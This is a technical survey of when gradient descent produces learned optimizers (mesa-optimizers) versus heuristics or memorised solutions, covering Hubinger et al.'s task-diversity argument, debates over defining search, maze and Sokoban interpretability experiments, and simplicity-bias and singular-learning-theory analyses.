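# When gradient descent produces learned optimizers rather than memorised or heuristic solutions

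## Learned optimizers, heuristics and memorised answers

A learned optimizer is a neural network that has acquired its own search procedure through training. For each input, it generates or refines candidate answers and selects among them by an internal criterion. A network can also reach low error without such a search, by storing answers or by applying rules of thumb that lead directly from features of the input to an output. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced most of the subject's vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, including "mesa-optimizer", the other common name for a learned optimizer, and asked under what circumstances training would produce one. Much of the later disagreement is about what should count as a learned optimizer.

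### Gradient descent and its many solutions

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training begins with random weights and a set of examples. A formula, the loss, measures how badly the network does on those examples, and calculus supplies the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

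$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer. It is a local search: it moves from one setting of the weights to a neighbouring one, so it can miss an excellent network if no roughly downhill route leads there.

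Without a penalty on the weights, two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. A large network usually has a vast number of weight settings that fit the examples equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one of these settings rather than another. It can come from the architecture, the starting weights, a penalty on large weights, or the way gradient descent updates the weights.

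### Three networks for one maze task

Suppose a network receives a drawing of a maze, with the start and exit marked, and must output a path as a list of moves. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to moves that reach the exit. Every training maze is "perfect", meaning exactly one path joins any two cells.

One network might hold a memorised solution, with weights that amount to a table listing a path for each training maze. Given one of these mazes, it outputs the stored path.

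Another network might use a heuristic, a direct rule from features of the input to an output, without comparing candidates. One example is keeping your right hand on the wall, which means turning right if there is an opening, otherwise going straight on, otherwise turning left, otherwise turning back. To choose a move, the network needs only the walls around the current cell and the direction of the last move. In a perfect maze this rule always reaches the exit, though with detours into dead ends.

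Or the network might run breadth-first search before it outputs anything. It marks the start with 0, every open cell next to the start with 1, every unmarked open cell next to those with 2, and so on until it marks the exit. Then it steps back from the exit to the start, each time moving to an adjacent cell whose mark is one lower, and outputs that path in reverse. The path is the shortest because the search extends all routes together, one step at a time, and keeps the first to reach the exit. The network's weights contain this search procedure rather than the path for any particular maze.

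### What counts as search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. Their counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no algorithm; its designer did the optimizing. The flooding network is a learned optimizer by this definition, because it searches through the set of routes with the objective of reaching the exit. The table and the wall-follower are more like bottle caps, since gradient descent did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues concede, though, that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

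Their definition also leaves out much that people might want to call optimization. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds. A selection system constructs options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and finally outputs a single choice. A control system gets only one run through the world, so every decision along the way counts. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can probably steer by formulae without ever comparing flight plans. Thermostats and plants are also controllers. A chess program does both, because it has a single game to play well and chooses its moves by examining a great many. Demski observed that the 2019 definition covers only selection. Selection is defined by what happens inside a system, whereas controllers are judged by their effects, so even a very effective controller would fall outside the definition.

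The wall-follower is a controller, but the distinction is less sharp than the labels suggest. If a network applied the right-hand rule in its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output), deleted the dead ends, and then output its moves, it would be performing depth-first search, a standard search algorithm. Both cases use the same rule and differ in whether the false starts happen before the network outputs any moves. Demski offers his two categories as clusters of cases rather than a formal distinction, and admits he is still somewhat confused about it.

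Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, drew the line elsewhere, with terms from Bayesian statistics. Given a new problem $x$, a direct optimizer works out the best answer to that problem on the spot,

$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y C(y, x),$$

where $C$ is the cost of answer $y$. An amortised optimizer has already learned a function $f_\phi$ from problems to answers, by adjusting the parameters $\phi$ on a dataset of earlier problems, and now simply evaluates $f_\phi(x)$. The word comes from accounting: learning the function is expensive, but each later use is cheap, so the cost spreads over many uses. The saving can be very large. According to a tutorial by Amos (2022), methods of this kind can solve problems many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary optimization, because they exploit the structure that similar problems share.

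In Millidge's terms, almost all of contemporary machine learning is amortised, and the table and the wall-follower clearly are. The question is then whether a direct optimizer ever forms inside the amortised function. One might, because the best way to predict the solution to some problems is to solve them. It might form within one forward pass, a single run of the calculation from input to output, or across several passes, as when a language model writes text that it later reads back. People often build systems that deliberately mix the two approaches. The Go program AlphaGo uses learned guesses to guide an explicit tree search, and Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mixture too.

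In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth disagreed about what "search" means. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, used the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, so that evaluating more candidates counts as more search. He doubted that training favours such processes, because evaluating many candidates takes a lot of computation. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that people were picturing "babble and prune", the proposing and discarding of whole plans, and that this is a poor picture of how good search works. He defined a general-purpose search process as one that takes in any problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it, by whatever method. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that their calendar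 is tight, finds a free hour, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, rather than listing possible trips and scoring them.

Vendrov and Wentworth both count gradient descent as search, but for different reasons. Vendrov's reason is that on realistic problems it typically evaluates the objective at millions of points. Wentworth's is that it accepts a very broad class of objectives and returns a point that scores well, and he thinks almost none of its algorithmic work comes from evaluating consequences. Vendrov would not call five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters very search-like, whereas Wentworth's definition does not depend on the number of steps.

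A* is a route-finding algorithm that always extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total length. The total is the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls. Both also call A* search, though Wentworth stresses that even A* finds routes to intermediate points and builds on them, rather than proposing complete routes and throwing out the bad ones.

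Gauss–Jordan elimination is hard to classify. It solves a system of linear equations by combining rows until each row gives the value of one unknown, and it never tries out an answer. Vendrov found it strange to call this search and complained that Wentworth's description would include it. Wentworth's definition excludes methods that work on only a small number of problems. There are infinitely many linear systems, but the definition does not specify whether they count as a broad class. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, classed matrix inversion, a close relative of Gauss–Jordan elimination, as a powerful heuristic and preferred to keep "search" for procedures that weigh proposals.

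Human reasoning is even harder to classify. Vendrov estimates that a human problem-solver directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on abstraction and analogy, which he calls "not very search-like". Wentworth treats human planning as the model of search. A network that reasoned as people do would therefore be a clear example of search for Wentworth and a marginal one for Vendrov, even if they agreed about every computation inside it. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues more generally that some algorithms unambiguously qualify as search, but nobody has a good account of the class they belong to.

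From here on, "search" has the narrower sense, in which the network generates or refines candidate answers as it runs and selects among them by a criterion. Some authors use the wider sense, so a claim that networks learn to search can be true in Wentworth's sense and false in Vendrov's.

### Evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside

The table, the wall-follower and the flood all reach the exit every time on the training mazes, so success rates on those mazes can't be used to tell them apart. Researchers who train networks on mazes face the same problem. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), agents learned to take fairly short routes through random 10×10 mazes, but the researchers warned that this success did not establish that the network encoded direction or distance. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) discusses a language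 model that output maze paths directly and did about as well on small mazes as one that first wrote out an A* search, though a gap opened as the mazes grew. The paper interprets this as evidence that the direct model had internalised the search for small mazes, but heuristics good enough for small mazes would give the same scores.

A network's outputs can be weak evidence of how it computes them. In *TACIT* (2026), a network learned to draw the path through a maze, and its drawings went from a blur, through broken fragments, to a clean line over the course of training. The paper infers that the network uses a strategy fundamentally different from breadth-first or depth-first search, a kind of direct perception of the whole maze. But the drawings show how the network improved during training, not the steps the trained network takes to solve a maze. A flood-fill search would also leave no trace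 in the final drawing.

One response is to define planning by behaviour. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) studied networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They took what they called a behaviourist approach, treating planning as a property of how the agent acts, and asked whether a network that emulated a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out because of its mechanism. This definition is reasonable. It cannot answer Hubinger and colleagues' question, which is about mechanism, but the tests that come with it are still useful evidence.

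The table fails on any maze outside the training set, because it has no entry for it. New mazes expose the wall-follower only if they differ in kind from the training mazes. If the start is by the outer wall and the exit is beside a freestanding block of wall in the middle, the right-hand rule can circle forever, while the flood still reaches the exit. The flood also works on larger mazes. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a mostly hand-built program that spreads a front outward from the goal found a shortest path in all 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells, and the same rule solved every perfect maze up to 240 cells on a side. Guez and colleagues ran a comparable test on a trained network. Their larger network, trained on levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven. These tests are inconclusive, because a large set of heuristics may cover every new case the experimenter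 thinks of, and a genuine search will fail on a large maze if the network has too few layers for the flood to reach the exit.

Another test is to give the network extra computing time. A search can use the time to look further ahead, but a lookup table or a rule that maps input to output in one step cannot benefit. When Guez and colleagues made their Sokoban networks spend up to ten steps without acting at the start of a level, the networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that extra steps help most on levels with long solutions, as one would expect of a planner, but that the benefit does not track the number of positions A* would have to examine. So the network is probably not running anything like A*. A gain from extra time shows that the network refines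 its answer step by step, but it could do this without comparing alternatives.

Changing a network's activations tests its mechanism most directly. In a maze with two routes, an experimenter could find the activations that hold the flood's marks and overwrite some of them as though a wall blocked the shorter route. If the network then output the longer route, that would show it used the marks to choose its route. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a Sokoban network of the design Guez's team introduced. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict how the agent would later move across each square. Then, in levels with a short route and a long route, they added the probes' learned vectors to the activations. When they edited the last layer,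 the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size.

That result shows that the agent's activations contain something like a plan, which steers its behaviour. Bush and colleagues also require a planner to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence for this is mainly examples in which the decoded plan starts along a tempting route and then changes. These examples are suggestive, but showing that a network compares alternatives takes more evidence than showing that it has a plan.

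The rest of this report covers which conditions of task, data, architecture and training lead gradient descent to something like search rather than heuristics or memorised answers, and when we should not expect it. It starts with the theoretical arguments that varied tasks and short descriptions favour search, and that limits on computation count against it. It then describes controlled experiments on single tasks, in-context learning (adapting to a new task from examples in the input, with the weights unchanged) and search problems, followed by what researchers have found inside game-playing networks and language models.

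## The 2019 argument from task diversity and training method

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that gradient descent is more likely to produce a learned optimizer when the training tasks are more varied. They start from the idea that only a few of a network's possible behaviors perform well, so good performance requires some selection among them. Gradient descent can do this selection in advance by tuning the weights, or the trained network can do part of it while it runs. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so training can put the rules into the weights and the network doesn't need to search. By contrast, they suggest, search seems to have helped humans survive on the savanna.

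### Splitting the work between training and run time

In this argument, selection is measured in bits, and each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the underlying measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the fraction of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which gives $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits.

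Suppose an environment consists of $N$ instances, such as $N$ different mazes, and each needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions). The model has three other quantities:

- $P$ is the number of bits that gradient descent applies over the whole of training. Hubinger and colleagues take it to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the number of bits that the trained network applies to each instance at run time.
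- $f(x)$ is the number of bits of training needed to build a network that can do this.

Training spends $f(x)$ on building the search and the rest, $P - f(x)$, on tuning the policies. Tuning $N$ unrelated policies by $k$ bits each takes $Nk$ bits, so each instance gets only $(P - f(x))/N$. The search, by contrast, works on one instance at a time and contributes all of its $x$ bits to that instance. If training settles on the split that gives each instance the most bits, then

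$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P.$$

Where $f$ is smooth, the slope of the expression in brackets is $1 - f'(x)/N$, which is zero when

$$f'(x) = N.$$

One more bit of search uses $f'(x)$ bits of training, which would otherwise have given each instance $f'(x)/N$ bits of tuning. Adding search is a net gain until that lost tuning reaches one bit per instance. That point is a maximum if each extra bit of search uses more training than the last. The result there must still be better than at $x = 0$, because building any search at all may require some training up front.

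### A worked example

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. For illustration, let $P = 1000$, $f(0) = 0$, and $f(x) = 100 + x^2$ for any $x$ above zero. The 100 is the up-front cost of a working search. With tuning alone, each instance gets $1000/N$ bits. With search, $f'(x) = 2x = N$ gives $x = N/2$, and the total is

$$\frac{900 - N^2/4}{N} + \frac{N}{2} = \frac{900}{N} + \frac{N}{4}.$$

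| Instances ($N$) | Bits per instance, tuning only | Bits of search ($x$) | Bits of tuning alongside search | Total with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 | 20 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Tuning gives each instance more bits at 10 instances, the two are equal at 20, and search gives more at 40. The last row shows the effect of the limit $f(x) \le P$. Training can put at most 1,000 bits into the search, so $x$ cannot exceed 30. It reaches 30 at 60 instances, and from then on all 1,000 bits go into the search. Each instance then gets 30 bits however many instances there are, while the figure for tuning alone keeps falling towards zero.

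The tie at 20 does not depend on $P$, because a larger $P$ helps both options equally. Evan Hubinger did say in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that more computation in training makes learned optimizers more likely, but his reason was that long training favours simple solutions. The jump from no search to 10 bits of search comes from the constant term in $f(x)$, which this example adds to the 2019 formula. If $f(x)$ were just $x^2$, a little search would be worthwhile at any $N$.

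The paper also notes that a network has limited computation at run time, which separately limits $x$. If the network in the example could do at most 5 bits of search, building that search would take 125 bits of training and would be worthwhile only above 25 instances. If it could do at most 1 bit, the search would be worthwhile only above 101 instances.

### Heuristics that work across instances

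The most doubtful assumption is that every instance needs a completely different policy. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also published the argument as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where one commenter offered the language model GPT-2 as a counterexample because it does well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. The right-hand rule for perfect mazes is another counterexample, because it only has to be learned once, so the training effort isn't divided by $N$.

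Even a small amount of sharing can reverse the result. Suppose that 5% of all tuning helps every instance equally and the other 95% has to be divided among them. Each instance then gets $(P - f(x))(0.05 + 0.95/N)$ bits of tuning. At 40 instances, tuning alone gives 73.75 bits, while the best combination with search gives about 69.8. Tuning alone stays ahead however many instances are added, because the second factor always exceeds 1/20, its value at the tie in the original example.

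A defender can reply that training eventually exhausts the shared heuristics. Suppose instead that the first 200 bits of tuning help every instance and all further tuning is specific to one. At 40 instances, tuning alone gives 220 bits and search gives 227.5. Search leads by 7.5 bits, as before, and the two again tie at 20 instances. So the result depends on how much work each instance still needs once training has found the shared heuristics. A perfect maze needs very little if any route to the exit will do, but chess positions may need much more.

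Wentworth also replied that a search can contain the shared heuristics. A general way to produce heuristics is to ignore some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide. The straight-line estimate for mazes, for example, comes from ignoring the walls. Such heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so the same ones can guide searches for many goals. Search is also recursive. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may go through Sacramento, and the same procedure can plan each leg. He concluded that training should favour a single search procedure that accepts any goal, since it takes less space than many specialised ones. Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent does not select for search, replied that the point about general methods for producing heuristics was strong and had moved him substantially towards expecting something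 like A* inside trained networks. He thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly.

### The cost of a search and the value of a bit

The model also assumes that $f(x)$ does not depend on $N$. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter on the forum post called this "blatantly false", because efficient searches exploit the structure of particular problems. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but very hard in general. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that the cost would vary, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need, rather than how hard it is to build. The commenter had the opposite intuition. In the worked example, the tie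 comes at twice the square root of the up-front cost, so raising that cost to 400 would move the tie from 20 instances to 40. If the up-front cost rose quickly enough with $N$, search would never catch up.

The same commenter pointed out that search generalizes well only if the network can work out what its options are, what each would lead to, and how good the outcome would be. In chess, the rules supply the first two. In a less familiar environment, the network has to learn them, and that learning may depend on heuristics that fail on new instances.

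Bits of tuning and bits of search can be added only if they rule out different plans. Suppose tuning rules out the worse three-quarters of all plans, which is 2 bits, and a search then picks from the best eighth of the remainder, which is 3 bits. The result is in the top thirty-second of all plans, which is 5 bits. If the search instead picks from the best eighth of all plans, it repeats the work of the tuning, and the total is only 3 bits. To avoid this, training has to build what it has already learned into the search, which is another reason for the resources a search needs to depend on the environment.

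More bits also may not raise the score much. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem in which half of all solutions score at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit is enough to reach that score, and a further 100 bits can add at most 0.01. In an environment like this, building a search would barely lower the loss, however large $N$ was.

It is also unclear how to count the bits in $P$. One commenter asked how many times gradient descent halves the space it searches, and another suggested measuring the fraction of all weight settings whose loss is at least as low as the loss training reached. By that measure, further training steps add no bits once the loss stops falling, so $P$ is not proportional to the number of steps.

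Finally, the $x$ bits applied at run time need not come from search in the narrow sense. The right-hand rule, for instance, also selects each move at run time. So the formula at most favours networks that compute something about the current instance, and these networks may not be learned optimizers by the paper's definition.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say it makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". It shows that their conclusion follows from a definite set of assumptions and helps identify which ones matter most. It cannot show that any real network is past the tie, because they give no way to measure $f$. The value of $N$ is also ambiguous. One environment might always have the same broad features with random details, while another has two very different families of similar instances, and it is unclear which has the larger $N$. They suggest varying diversity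 at one level while holding the others fixed, which is possible in a controlled experiment but not with data like internet text.

### When there is too little time to adapt

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a similar trade-off in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. In each episode, an agent makes $T$ choices between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one with an unknown average payoff, $\mu$. This average is drawn afresh for each episode from a bell curve centred on $-1$ with spread $\sigma_p$, and individual payoffs vary around it with spread $\sigma_l$. The agent can always take the safe option, which amounts to a fixed heuristic, or it can try the risky option $n$ times and then decide. The best number of trials is

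$$n^* = \arg\max_n \left[-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T - n)\,\mu\, p(\hat\mu > 0)\big]\right],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after the trials. Each trial costs 1 on average, and the second term is the expected payoff from taking the risky option for the rest of the episode if it looks good.

When $\sigma_p$ is small, the risky option is almost never better, so learning is pointless. It is also pointless when episodes vary a lot but individual payoffs are so noisy that the agent cannot learn enough in time to benefit. Longer episodes make learning worthwhile in more cases. The recurrent networks that Lange and Sprekeler trained followed this pattern. Learning an average isn't search, but these findings suggest qualifying the 2019 argument to say that variety favours work at run time only if the network has time to finish it and use the result.

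### Board games and evolution

Hubinger and colleagues used Go, chess and shogi as their main examples of tasks that tuning alone handles badly. These games have far too many positions for training to cover them all, and in 2019 the best programs relied on a hard-coded tree search. The researchers thought that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, given reasonable limits on computation.

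The commenter who had objected to a fixed $f$ disagreed, and expected a large enough bundle of heuristics to play chess well. Hubinger and colleagues replied that AlphaZero without its tree search plays at about International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman, and that they suspected its network already did some search internally. Strong play without the external tree search doesn't settle the disagreement, since it could come from heuristics or from search inside the network.

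Another commenter invented a game in which players take turns adding an A or a B to a string. After each turn, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with one that looks random. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the result is 1. Heuristics seem useless here because there seems to be no way to judge a move without working out where it leads. If the game always starts from an empty string, there are only 1,024 ways to play it, so a network could memorise them all, but a random starting string prevents this. The first commenter then limited their claim to "realistic" tasks, which they did not know how to define.

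Dota 2, a complex team video game, is a harder case for the 2019 argument. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, a system that played the game at a roughly professional level, relied on many heuristics and probably little search. If he was right, a varied environment and strong performance were not enough to produce a learned optimizer.

The paper's other example is biological evolution, which it treats as a base optimizer. Evolution tunes the behaviour of plants directly, and because this tuning has to cover a very wide range of conditions, plant behaviour has to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can use information from their surroundings to work out what to do. Humans can therefore find good policies in situations they did not evolve for, and can do new things such as building computers.

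Evolution shows that local improvement can produce something that searches, but it is much weaker evidence about how often gradient descent will do so. Hubinger and colleagues did not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and in the interview Hubinger called humans a "relatively non-central" example of a learned optimizer. One difference that may matter a great deal is that evolution changes DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues call the indirect route an information funnel. A brain that has to grow from a limited amount of DNA needs a compact description, and a general search procedure may be more compact than a long list of responses. Vendrov argued that this difference weakens the analogy, since modern networks have a vast number of weights and no such bottleneck. He also doubted that search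 explains why humans outperform other species, and gave more credit to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge.

### The other conditions

Hubinger and colleagues treat pressure towards compression, of which an information funnel is one source, as a separate argument for search. If training favours solutions with short descriptions, as some evidence suggests, it may favour a rule for finding good actions over a long list of them. They expect the effect to be strongest when tasks differ in their details but share high-level features, as chess positions do. Random noise has no shared features, so a network trained to classify it has nothing to compress. The argument can apply even to a single maze. If the maze is long enough, a list of every turn takes more space than a general path-finding algorithm, so a strong preference for short descriptions could produce a network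 that solves every maze after training on one.

Restricting the task should make learned search less likely, because training can prepare for a narrow range of instances. The paper suggests that developers could build many narrow AI services instead of one general system. Hard-coding a search into the system should also reduce the need for a learned one, though Hubinger said in the interview that a learned search could still form inside a component if the built-in search did not suit the problem.

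Modelling humans might make search more likely. People often plan, so a network that predicts them may need to represent planning, and it could then reuse that representation for its own task. This could apply to any network trained on human-produced data. One commenter objected that a system can reason about photosynthesis without being able to photosynthesise. Another participant called the argument "pretty speculative" and distinguished a network that contains a model of someone else's planning from one that itself reasons like a human. Only the second kind is clearly a learned optimizer.

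Reachability, meaning whether a roughly downhill route leads to a solution, usually counts against search, since half of a search algorithm may be useless. The formula assumes that training can get a search by using $f(x)$ bits. In practice, training might not reach one even with many more bits than that. Lange and Sprekeler's experiment shows how much the starting point can matter. They trained 1,000 networks with different random starts on a version of their task in which learning was only slightly better than always choosing the safe option. Some learned, and others never tried the risky option.

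Statefulness makes search easier, because a network that can store intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a long computation. A penalty on computation time should have the opposite effect, since it rewards working out heuristics during training. The paper conjectures that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a learned optimizer.

The effect of model capacity is more ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues define capacity as the range of algorithms that a network can represent, and a wider range is more likely to include a search algorithm. But they also say that a tight limit on size favours search, because it forces the network to compress its policy. Counting parameters does not resolve this, since, as a commenter noted, a lookup table can have a very large capacity in the usual sense but can never search.

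### Predictions

The paper offers these conditions as hypotheses and reports no experiments on them. Experiments could test their implications, though success rates alone would not be enough.

- **Variety.** With the network and the training budget fixed, search should become more common as the number of distinct instances grows. The change should be sudden if a search has a large up-front cost. Adding a shortcut that works on every instance should delay it or prevent it.
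- **One long maze.** If compression is strong enough, a network trained on a single long maze should sometimes learn to solve others. The diversity formula gives the opposite result in the worked example, since with $N = 1$ tuning wins by 1,000 bits to about 900.
- **Time to compute.** On equally varied tasks, networks with more layers, recurrence or some other way to store intermediate results should search more often than shallow ones.
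- **Reachability.** When search is only slightly better than heuristics, identical training runs with different random starts should sometimes end in different kinds of solution. Starting with easy problems, on which a partial search already helps, should produce more searchers.
- **Built-in search.** Removing a hard-coded search from a system, and training it to the same level of performance, should make a learned search more likely.

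The effect of network size is the most disputed. Hubinger and colleagues expect a wider range of possible algorithms to make search more likely. The commenter who defended heuristics in chess expected that if a network was doing something like a tree search, a larger network given the same training would use heuristics instead. A fair test would vary the number of weights and the number of consecutive computing steps separately, because extra weights give a network room for more heuristics, while extra steps give it time to search.

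## Simplicity pressure and the length of a search program

Hubinger and colleagues' compression argument for learned search has two premises: that training favours solutions with short descriptions, a tendency called simplicity pressure, and that a search has the shortest description of any solution to a varied task. Either premise could be true without the other, since training might favour short descriptions when the shortest solution is a heuristic, or a search might be the shortest solution when length has no effect on which solution training finds.

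### Counting the bits

The description length of a solution is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, $K(f)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, because a program in one language will run in another if you put an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every function, so researchers use stand-ins.

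A short description is no use if its answers are wrong. The two-part code therefore adds the bits for the model to the bits for correcting its errors:

$$L(\text{model}) + \sum_{(x,y)} -\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$ for the input $x$. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 needs no correction. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs three.

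Suppose that the direct route through each maze passes 30 junctions, each with two branches. A table then needs 30 bits per maze, one for each junction. A heuristic such as "take the branch that points more directly towards the exit" might take 200 bits to write and be right at 92% of junctions. Correcting its errors needs about 0.4 bits per junction, or 12 bits per maze. A search might take 1,000 bits to write and make no errors.

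| Mazes | Table | Heuristic | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 330 | 332 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 360 | 344 | 1,000 |
| 66 | 1,980 | 992 | 1,000 |
| 67 | 2,010 | 1,004 | 1,000 |

The table is shortest up to 11 mazes, the heuristic from 12 to 66, and the search from 67. These figures are only illustrative, and they depend on how accurate the heuristic is. The search would be shortest from 34 mazes if no heuristic did better than a coin toss, but only from 201 if the heuristic left just 4 bits of errors per maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that one long maze might be enough. By this rough estimate, that maze would need more than 2,000 junctions before the search was the shortest way to describe its route.

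The choice of language matters at this scale. In a language with a built-in path-finding instruction, the search might take 50 bits and be the shorter program from the second maze onward. Mathematicians can ignore a 950-bit constant when $K$ is in the billions, but here it determines which program is shorter.

The two-part code also has the same total length whether the heuristic's errors are left uncorrected or the network stores the corrections in its weights. Training to zero loss will store the corrections. At 40 mazes, the shortest perfect solution is therefore a heuristic with a list of exceptions, and it would have the same training accuracy as a search.

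### Counting functions and counting weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested for simplicity pressure on a task small enough to analyse in detail. They studied functions that take seven binary digits and return one. Each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs, one for each possible input, so there are $2^{128}$ functions (about $3 \times 10^{38}$). The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights of an untrained ten-layer network and recorded which function each setting computed. As a stand-in for $K$ they used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a string consists largely of repeated stretches.

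The probability of drawing a particular function of complexity $K$ fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of functions of that complexity grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two effects cancelled, and the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. Without this bias, nearly all the functions drawn would have been complex.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training half perfectly, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the test half. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple. The researchers also weakened the bias by starting from larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function, but this no longer offset the growth in the number of complex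 ones, and the networks generalised much worse on simple targets. Larger starting weights also hurt performance on two standard image datasets. This is good evidence that the bias matters, because the architecture stayed the same while the bias changed.

The results also bear on a dispute about counting arguments. A counting argument is an inference that training will probably produce a certain kind of solution because most solutions that fit the data are of that kind. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise, since functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere vastly outnumber those that succeed. For example, the trained networks succeed on the seven-digit task even though nearly all of the $2^{64}$ functions fail.

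One reply is to count weight settings or programs instead of functions. Suppose programs are strings of $B$ bits and a solution uses only the first $k$. The other $B - k$ bits can take any values, so $2^{B-k}$ strings implement that solution. At 100 mazes, the heuristic with its exceptions takes 1,400 bits and the search takes 1,000, so there are $2^{400}$ times as many versions of the search as of the heuristic. This answers the objection, because most solutions counted this way are short. But the conclusion then depends entirely on how many weight settings implement a search and how many implement a heuristic, which is much harder to establish than the number of functions.

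Mingard and colleagues' figures can't settle that, because they measure the complexity of a function's outputs rather than the length of a program. The scrambling function SHA-256 has a short program, but its outputs look random by a Lempel–Ziv measure. A short search program likewise generates correct routes through mazes, but these may look less regular than routes that always head towards the exit. In that case, the bias they measured would favour the heuristic. Their method also can't distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

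Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the count with the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss for a single weight $w$ is $w^2$, the weight can range from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the range is wider and $\lambda = 1/4$. A weight that doesn't affect the output, such as one leading out of a neuron that never fires, can take any value and adds nothing to $\lambda$. A solution that leaves many weights free has a low $\lambda$, however many weights the network has.

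For a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all weight settings and updates it on $n$ examples, the theory gives each region of similar solutions a free energy of approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region. The learner puts most of its belief in the region with the lowest $F$. The formula closely resembles the two-part code, with $nL$ as the cost of errors and $\lambda \log n$ as the cost of the model. The model's cost rises slowly with $n$ because more data pin the weights down more precisely.

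Suppose that a heuristic has $\lambda = 5$ and an average loss of 0.01, while a search has $\lambda = 50$ and no loss. With 10,000 examples, the heuristic's free energy is about 146 and the search's is about 461. With 100,000 examples, the figures are about 1,058 and 576. The two free energies are equal at around 48,600 examples, and above that number the Bayesian learner gives more posterior weight to the search.

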